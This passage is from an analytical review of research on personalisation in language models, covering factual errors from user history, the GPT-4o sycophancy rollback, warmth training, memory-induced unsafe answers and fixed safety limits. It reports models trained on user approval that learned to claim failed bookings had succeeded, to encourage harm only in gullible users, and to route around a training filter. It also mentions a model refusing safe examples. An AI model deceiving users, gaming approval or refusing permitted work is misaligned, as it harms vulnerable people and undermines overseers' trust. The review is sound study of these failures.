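A user's past conversations contain claims about the world, so they can mislead a model more directly than a style preference can. *When Personalization Misleads* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) defines a personalisation-induced hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the same model answers correctly without the user's history. The paper's benchmark, PFQABench, contains 500 questions that require the history and 500 factual questions whose answers should not depend on it.

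They also varied how much history went into the prompt. Factual accuracy fell on all three models tested as the amount of history increased. This is one of the few experiments that vary the amount of personalisation in steps, but it does so through the prompt and involves no reward.

To reduce these errors, Sun and colleagues trained a small detector to estimate from the model's internal activity whether the history is distorting an answer. A hard correction removes the change that the history caused in that activity whenever the estimated risk passes a threshold. A soft correction nudges the activity towards factual recall when the risk is high and towards use of the history when it is low. A mixed version uses the soft correction below the threshold and the hard one above it. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B when the history reaches it as a user profile:

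| Correction | Personal questions correct | Factual questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2% | 17.2% |
| Soft | 48.4% | 20.8% |
| Mixed | 46.4% | 75.2% |
| Hard | 37.6% | 80.8% |

The mixed correction recovered most of the factual accuracy with almost no loss on the personal questions, so better personal fit does not always require lower accuracy. Factual and personal questions need different treatment, and the detector can usually distinguish them. A single weight for both would do worse, which is a reason to let λ depend on the prompt.

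The uncorrected score of 17.2% doesn't mean that personalised assistants usually get facts wrong. Sun and colleagues built the benchmark to expose this kind of error, and ordinary questions will often be unrelated to the user's past claims.

They also simulated the effect on learning, using small language models as students who asked a larger model for help with questions they could not answer. Students with a personalised teacher ended up 10.5% less accurate on average than those with an ordinary one. The mixed correction recovered about 7 points. A person might notice a dubious explanation that a small model accepts, so the size of this effect may not carry over to people.

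In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the separate effects of user profiles and retrieved memories by switching each on and off in 13 models. They rewrote questions from standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and common sense to sound like a user's own. The memories came from conversations on similar topics but never contained the answer. Profiles reduced accuracy the most. The paper's headline figure of 45.9% refers to irrelevant personalisation, such as mentioning someone's job in an unrelated answer, rather than a fall in accuracy.

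*OP-Bench* (2026) offers a partial explanation. In its tests of assistants with memory, the system often retrieved memories unrelated to the question, and the models then gave those memories more attention per word than the question itself. Attention is only a rough guide to what causes a model's answer, but the pattern fits the harm done by irrelevant preferences in PERG.

People may not want this kind of personalisation either. *UXBench Pro* (2026) found that evaluators who knew nothing about the user preferred the answer written without a profile in 62.5% of comparisons. When they were shown the user's profile, this fell to 54.8%, still a majority. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants judged answers to their own questions and did not consistently prefer the versions personalised using their stored memories.

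### Which studies varied the weight

Almost none of these experiments varied λ. Among those that trained a model on two rewards, PARPO's three settings come closest to doing so, but their scores for solving the task correctly differed too little to show a trend.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REAR*, varied a weight more systematically, but while choosing among answers instead of during training. Their method needs no separate reward models. It scores an answer by how probable the language model finds it with and without the user's preference in the prompt:

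log P(answer | question) + s·[log P(answer | question, preference) − log P(answer | question)].

The first term serves as the general reward and the bracketed term as the personal one, so s corresponds to w in r_g + w·r_u. At s = 0 the preference has no influence. At s = 1 the score is the model's ordinary log-probability with the preference in its prompt, and values above 1 exaggerate the preference's effect.

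Suppose answer A has a log-probability of −10 without the preference and −12 with it, while answer B has −14 and −11. Their scores at scale s are −10 − 2s and −14 + 3s, so B overtakes A at s = 0.8. When Zhang and colleagues raised s, answers scored higher for following the preference and lower for helpfulness, which is direct evidence of a trade-off. But helpfulness is a broad judgement, and it can fall because an answer is narrower or less detailed, even if every fact is correct.

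Sorted by what the researchers changed, the main findings are:

| What changed | Study | Effect on general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Reward weight in training | PARPO | No clear trend over three settings |
| Preference weight when choosing answers | Zhang and colleagues, REAR | Helpfulness falls as the weight rises |
| Training data, personal signal only | Dong and colleagues | Losses on simulated users, but larger ones with pooled data |
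| Training data and persona in the prompt | Tang and colleagues | Reasoning falls, factuality rises |
| Training with a truth reward, weights fixed | Nguyen and colleagues | Accuracy rises |
| Preferences in the prompt | Okite and colleagues, PERG | 5 to 26% of correct answers lost |
| Preferences in the prompt | Li and colleagues, PrefDisco | Accuracy falls by 3.4 points, mostly in maths |
| Amount of history in the prompt | Sun and colleagues | Factual accuracy falls as history grows |
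| Profile and memory in the prompt | Wang and colleagues | Accuracy falls, most with profiles |

None of these studies measured factual accuracy or reasoning at several values of λ. Researchers could do part of this work for reward models without further training, because RewardBench requires only scores and two existing models' scores can be mixed directly. If the original reward model scores the better of two answers 2 points higher and a user's own model scores it 1 point lower, the mixture ranks the pair correctly when 2(1 − λ) − λ is positive, so λ must be below about 0.67. Counting the correctly ranked pairs at each λ would show how accuracy on reasoning falls from 84% to 77% on P-SOUPS. Accuracy might even rise at first if the two models make different mistakes.

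## Effects on safety and sycophancy

A model can do well on standard tests while becoming sycophantic. This happened in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after finishing its release.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) lists some of these signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The signals' relative weights affect how the finished model behaves.

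The April update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

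A reward can lose influence even if nobody lowers its weight. Suppose the primary reward has a weight of 0.7 and signals that track users' approval have a combined weight of 0.3. If developers add another approval signal with a weight of 0.75, the total rises to 1.75 and the primary reward's share falls from 70% to 40%. These figures are invented, because OpenAI published no weights.

OpenAI's offline tests, which score answers to fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. In A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new model and compare the results, people seemed to like it. Those results were partly based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the new reward had trained the model to improve. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded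 well, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. On Sunday night it reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The episode is good evidence that the mix of rewards matters in a deployed product, but weaker evidence about the personal weight λ. The ratings came from ChatGPT's users as a whole, so the new signal rewarded what people tended to like rather than what suited each user. OpenAI also made several changes at once and did not report how much each contributed. Memory may have contributed too, since OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

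### Why average scores can look fine

Users mostly approve of accurate answers, so a reward for approval and a reward for accuracy rank answers the same way on most prompts. The rankings differ when the truth is unwelcome. Since the mixing weight λ only scales the difference between the two rewards, changing it mainly affects the model's behaviour on those few prompts.

Suppose the rewards agree on 98 of 100 prompts, where both score a good answer 1 point above a bad one. On the other two, the accuracy reward scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the approval reward does the reverse. Let λ be the weight on approval. With β = 0.2 and a reference model that writes both answers equally often, the closed-form policy gives these results:

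| λ | Flattering answers on the two prompts | Accurate answers overall | Answers that users prefer overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 12% | 99.1% | 97.6% |
| 0.4 | 27% | 98.8% | 97.9% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| 0.6 | 73% | 97.9% | 98.8% |

Raising λ from 0.3 to 0.6 makes flattery six times as common on prompts where the rewards disagree, but lowers overall accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points. Approval also rises by 1.2 points, so an A/B test based on approval would favour the worse model. A test using only prompts where the rewards disagree would easily detect the change.

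OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, and it later trained against sycophancy directly. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI scored the model's responses to typical conversations for sycophancy and used that score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% less for paying users.

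If the same kind of grader supplied both the reward and the test scores, the model may partly have learned to avoid the sycophancy that the grader detects. The card's section on sycophancy doesn't state the weight of the new reward or how thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are now used.

In October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model after working with more than 170 mental health experts, and added tests for emotional reliance on the chatbot. It reported 65 to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards for sensitive conversations. A year later, the Hungarian news article *Egy korszak véget ér* (PCWPlus.hu) described OpenAI's continuing efforts to make ChatGPT contradict users when they are wrong.

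### Training on the approval of users the model can tell apart

A model trained on pooled ratings can still treat users differently if its prompt contains information about them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model. Other language models simulated the users and gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In the basic experiments, these ratings were the only reward, so all the weight was on user approval.

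In one setting, users asked for help with a booking and did not see that the booking tool had failed. They rated the model poorly when it admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In a political setting, the model learned to agree strongly with users' views, however extreme. In a therapy setting, it learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence when users wanted to hear that these were fine.

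These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training, although the starting model had already had safety training and mostly behaved well. The same pattern appeared in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

In a follow-up version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The prompt described each user's background, and the descriptions of the 2% included hints that the person was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result held even when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

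The closed-form policy explains why such a small group is enough. The best answer to a prompt depends on the rewards for that prompt, not on how often similar prompts occur. Suppose vulnerable users rate a harmful answer +1 and everyone else rates it −1. A model that cannot tell the two groups apart receives an average of −0.96 for the harmful answer and learns to avoid it, whereas a model that can tell them apart receives +1 by giving the answer only to vulnerable users. Information about users therefore removes the protection that the majority's disapproval would otherwise provide. If the vulnerable group is smaller, the model sees fewer examples from it and may learn more slowly, but the best policy stays the same.

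Standard tests hardly detected the problem. Williams and colleagues found that training often left scores on sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks unchanged, even when every user rewarded harmful behaviour. When only 2% of users did, the scores were no different from the original model's.

Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data also did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the data. It did improve the benchmark scores, which could give developers false confidence. The safety examples involved other prompts, so they didn't directly penalise the harmful answers that vulnerable users liked, and mixing them in is therefore not the same as giving a general reward 75% of the weight. P-RLHF's generic loss term similarly doesn't penalise such answers directly.

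The experiments show what training can do when users reward harm, but they don't measure how often real users do so. The researchers designed the simulated users to give exploitable ratings, and they describe one of their four settings as unrealistic. Results with real people have been milder. In PRISM-X, fine-tuned models were only slightly more sycophantic, though the conversations were not designed to elicit sycophancy.

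### Training for warmth

Many users like a friendly assistant, so a personalised reward could easily favour warmth. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether a warmer style alone makes models less accurate. They took 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer tone without changing their meaning. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten responses.

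The warm models made more mistakes on all four sets of questions. Their share of wrong answers rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which presumably describes particular models and conditions.

The gap in error rate between the warm and original models also depended on what else the user wrote. It grew to 11.9 percentage points when the user expressed sadness and shrank to 5.2 when the user showed deference to the model. When the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'.

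Dong and colleagues' results with pooled data suggest that fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the goal, so Ibrahim and colleagues needed a control. They fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models' error rates ranged from 13 points below the originals' to 3 points above, so fine-tuning itself probably did not cause the increase in errors. Answer length was not the main cause either, since the increase was still 7.0 points after adjusting for length.

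The rewritten training data could still explain part of the effect, because GPT-4o may have softened some facts along with the tone. The researchers compared only 50 of its rewrites with the originals. However, instructing three of the models to be warmer also tended to reduce accuracy, though the drop was smaller and inconsistent.

As in the GPT-4o case, standard tests showed little sign of a problem. The warm models did about as well as the originals on general knowledge and school maths, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates.

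The study used no reward, so it cannot show how large a weight on warmth would be safe. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together. Nguyen and colleagues' TriAlign, which rewarded truth and style together, offers some support for this. However, it relied on questions with known answers, and requests for personal advice often have none.

### Harmless memories and unsafe answers

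Personal information can weaken a model's safety behaviour even without further training. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduced PS-Bench, which measures how often a model gives unsafe answers to harmful requests with and without memories of a simulated user. The memories cover ordinary things such as hobbies, routines and work. The researchers tested five models, each with five memory systems that supplied three memories per request, and used an automatic judge to count the unsafe answers.

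| Model | Without memory | With memory, lowest | With memory, highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5% | 29.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 26.8% | 29.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9% | 24.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4% | 30.9% |

On average, unsafe answers became more common with every combination of model and memory system. They also increased in most of the eight harm categories, including self-harm and financial crime. The main exception was privacy, where memory sometimes reduced them.

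The size of the increase depended heavily on the design of the memory. Mem0, which stores fairly abstract summaries, caused the smallest increase in four of the five models. A-Mem, which keeps more detailed records of events, caused the largest increase in two models but the smallest in GPT-4o. Abstract memories therefore look safer overall, though not for every model.

Guo and colleagues argue that everyday details about a user make a harmful request look innocent. To test this, they added harmless conversations about a single theme, such as financial stress or loneliness. Unsafe answers increased mainly in the categories related to that theme, so the content of the memories mattered more than the amount.

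Some users were also at greater risk than others. When the researchers reworded the harmful requests to fit each user's life, the increase was largest for a bereaved user who relied on the assistant emotionally and small for a user who mostly discussed daily routines. Without memory, models handled the reworded requests about as safely as the originals.

A simple safeguard checked, before the model answered, whether any memory might make the request seem justified, and if so reminded the model not to use personal information that way. For GPT-4o-mini with the memory system MemOS, this cut unsafe answers from 28.7% to 19.6%, below the rate without memory. Its score on a test of remembering past conversations barely changed, from 44.2 to 44.9. With A-Mem, unsafe answers fell less, from 29.7% to 24.1%, and the memory score dropped from 30.0 to 24.4.

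These experiments did not mix rewards, so they do not show the effect of changing λ. But a general reward that has only scored answers to prompts without memories could miss the same failures, so developers should test it with users' memories in the prompt.

### Differences between user identities

Even one fact about a user can affect how safely a model responds. In *Exploring Safety-Utility Trade-Offs in Personalized Language Models*, Vijjini, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2024) told models that the user had one of 31 identities, such as a religion, nationality, gender or age group. They measured safety as the percentage of unsafe prompts the model declined, and utility as accuracy on knowledge, maths and programming questions.

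Stating any user identity made GPT-3.5 safer but usually less accurate, while it made GPT-4o more accurate. Models were typically safer when told that the user was a minor, but tended to be less safe when told that the user was non-binary.

To measure how unequal the treatment was, the researchers wrote each identity's safety and utility scores as a pair, f(u), and calculated

personalisation bias = √(average over identities of ‖f(u) − μ‖²),

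where μ is the average pair. If a model scores 90 for safety and 70 for utility with one identity, and 94 and 64 with another, the average pair is 92 and 67. Each identity is √(2² + 3²) = 3.6 from the average, so the bias is 3.6. The open models they compared scored between 1.63 and 4.76.

A low score only means that the model treats identities alike, so a model that was equally unsafe for everyone would score zero. A high safety score can also be misleading, because a model that becomes more likely to treat certain users' requests as harmful will decline more unsafe prompts. In one example, a model told that the user was Muslim treated a maths problem about renovating and selling a house as a request to promote illegal activity.

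Vijjini and colleagues reduced the bias of Llama-3.1-8B from 3.53 to 1.84 by instructing it not to let identity affect its reasoning or safety. Such instructions often lowered overall utility, though, and they may be unwise when different treatment is justified, as it is for a child.

### When personal information makes answers safer

Personalising less can make some users less safe, because a system that ignores who the user is gives a child and an adult the same answer to the same question.

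OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several safeguards that depend on the user. OpenAI trained the model to apply stricter limits to subjects such as sexual content, eating disorders and emotional reliance for users known or predicted to be under 18. The model can also refuse more readily when OpenAI has flagged a user as potentially high risk. Another safeguard combines warning signs from several conversations, because a single message may not reveal that someone is in danger.

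Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all six categories of tests for users under 18. Since this compares two different models, it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from using age.

*HyPerAlign* (Gârbacea and Tan, 2025) also presents a reduction of up to 70% in harmful output as a benefit of personalisation. But the prompts in that test contained general rules about when to refuse, not facts about individual users, so the result is weak evidence about user-specific safety.

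Raising λ does not necessarily provide this protection. Suppose a user who once had an eating disorder asks for a fasting plan. A detailed plan would suit most people, so its r_g is 0.8, compared with 0.6 for a cautious answer that suggests seeing a doctor. The user wants the plan, so r_u is 1.0 for the plan and 0.2 for the cautious answer. The plan scores higher on both rewards, so it scores higher at every λ. The general reward ignores the user's history, and the personal reward measures what the user wants. A safety check that takes the history into account could block the plan for this user and still allow it for others.

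### Keeping safety outside the weighted sum

Such a check can work as a fixed limit. The system rules out every answer whose safety score is below a threshold, then chooses among the rest by (1 − λ)·r_g + λ·r_u. This limit applies to every answer, unlike a floor on average r_g, so it is closer to what Guan and colleagues wanted for universal values.

The main advantage of a fixed safety limit is that no amount of user approval can make up for an unsafe answer. This matters because Dong and colleagues found that reward models fitted to users' choices can become worse at judging safety. A fixed limit also stays as strict when developers add new rewards. In the GPT-4o update, the protection against sycophancy depended on one reward's share of a total, so other changes could weaken it.

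OpenAI already uses a similar limit for disallowed content. With GPT-5, it began training models to be as helpful as possible within its safety policy, instead of either helping fully or refusing. OpenAI reports that this improved both safety and helpfulness. But it compared these models with ones trained to refuse, so the result doesn't show that a limit works better than a weighted sum.

How well a limit works also depends on the judge that enforces it. Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. In the therapy setting, the filter caught much of the harmful behaviour, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that passed. The filter was applied only during training,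 and checking each answer before the user sees it might have caught more of the obvious cases.

Sycophancy is hard to control with a threshold because it comes in degrees. One slightly flattering answer may be harmless, but a long series of them may not be. A graded penalty, like the one OpenAI used for GPT-5, seems better suited to sycophancy. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI also committed to blocking the release of models with behavioural problems, even when A/B tests look good, which sets a fixed limit on the whole model instead of on each answer.

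The most serious objection to a limit is that someone has to choose it. If it is too strict, it blocks harmless requests. Gârbacea and Tan wanted to use Llama 3 to work out rules for telling safe requests from unsafe ones, but the model refused even the safe examples. A limit can also impose one group's values on everyone. If a company shared the secular, individualist leaning that Zhang and colleagues found in language models, and set broad limits on religious or political answers, users could not override those limits at any λ.

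With a weighted sum, whoever sets λ and designs r_g also decides how much harm to accept in return for a better fit, and users can't easily see that decision. They can at least challenge a published limit. Either way, someone else is choosing for users, which is a reason to restrict fixed limits to serious harms that most people agree on and to leave things like tone and length up to them.

Even a narrow limit can require a difficult judgement. In the sleep-remedy example, a ban on false medical claims would exclude answer C, but whoever applies the ban must still decide whether to allow answer B, which is friendly but leaves out a minor caveat. If they allow it, the user will get B about 95% of the time at λ = 1 (with β = 0.2). If they don't, the user gets the accurate but dry answer A at every λ.
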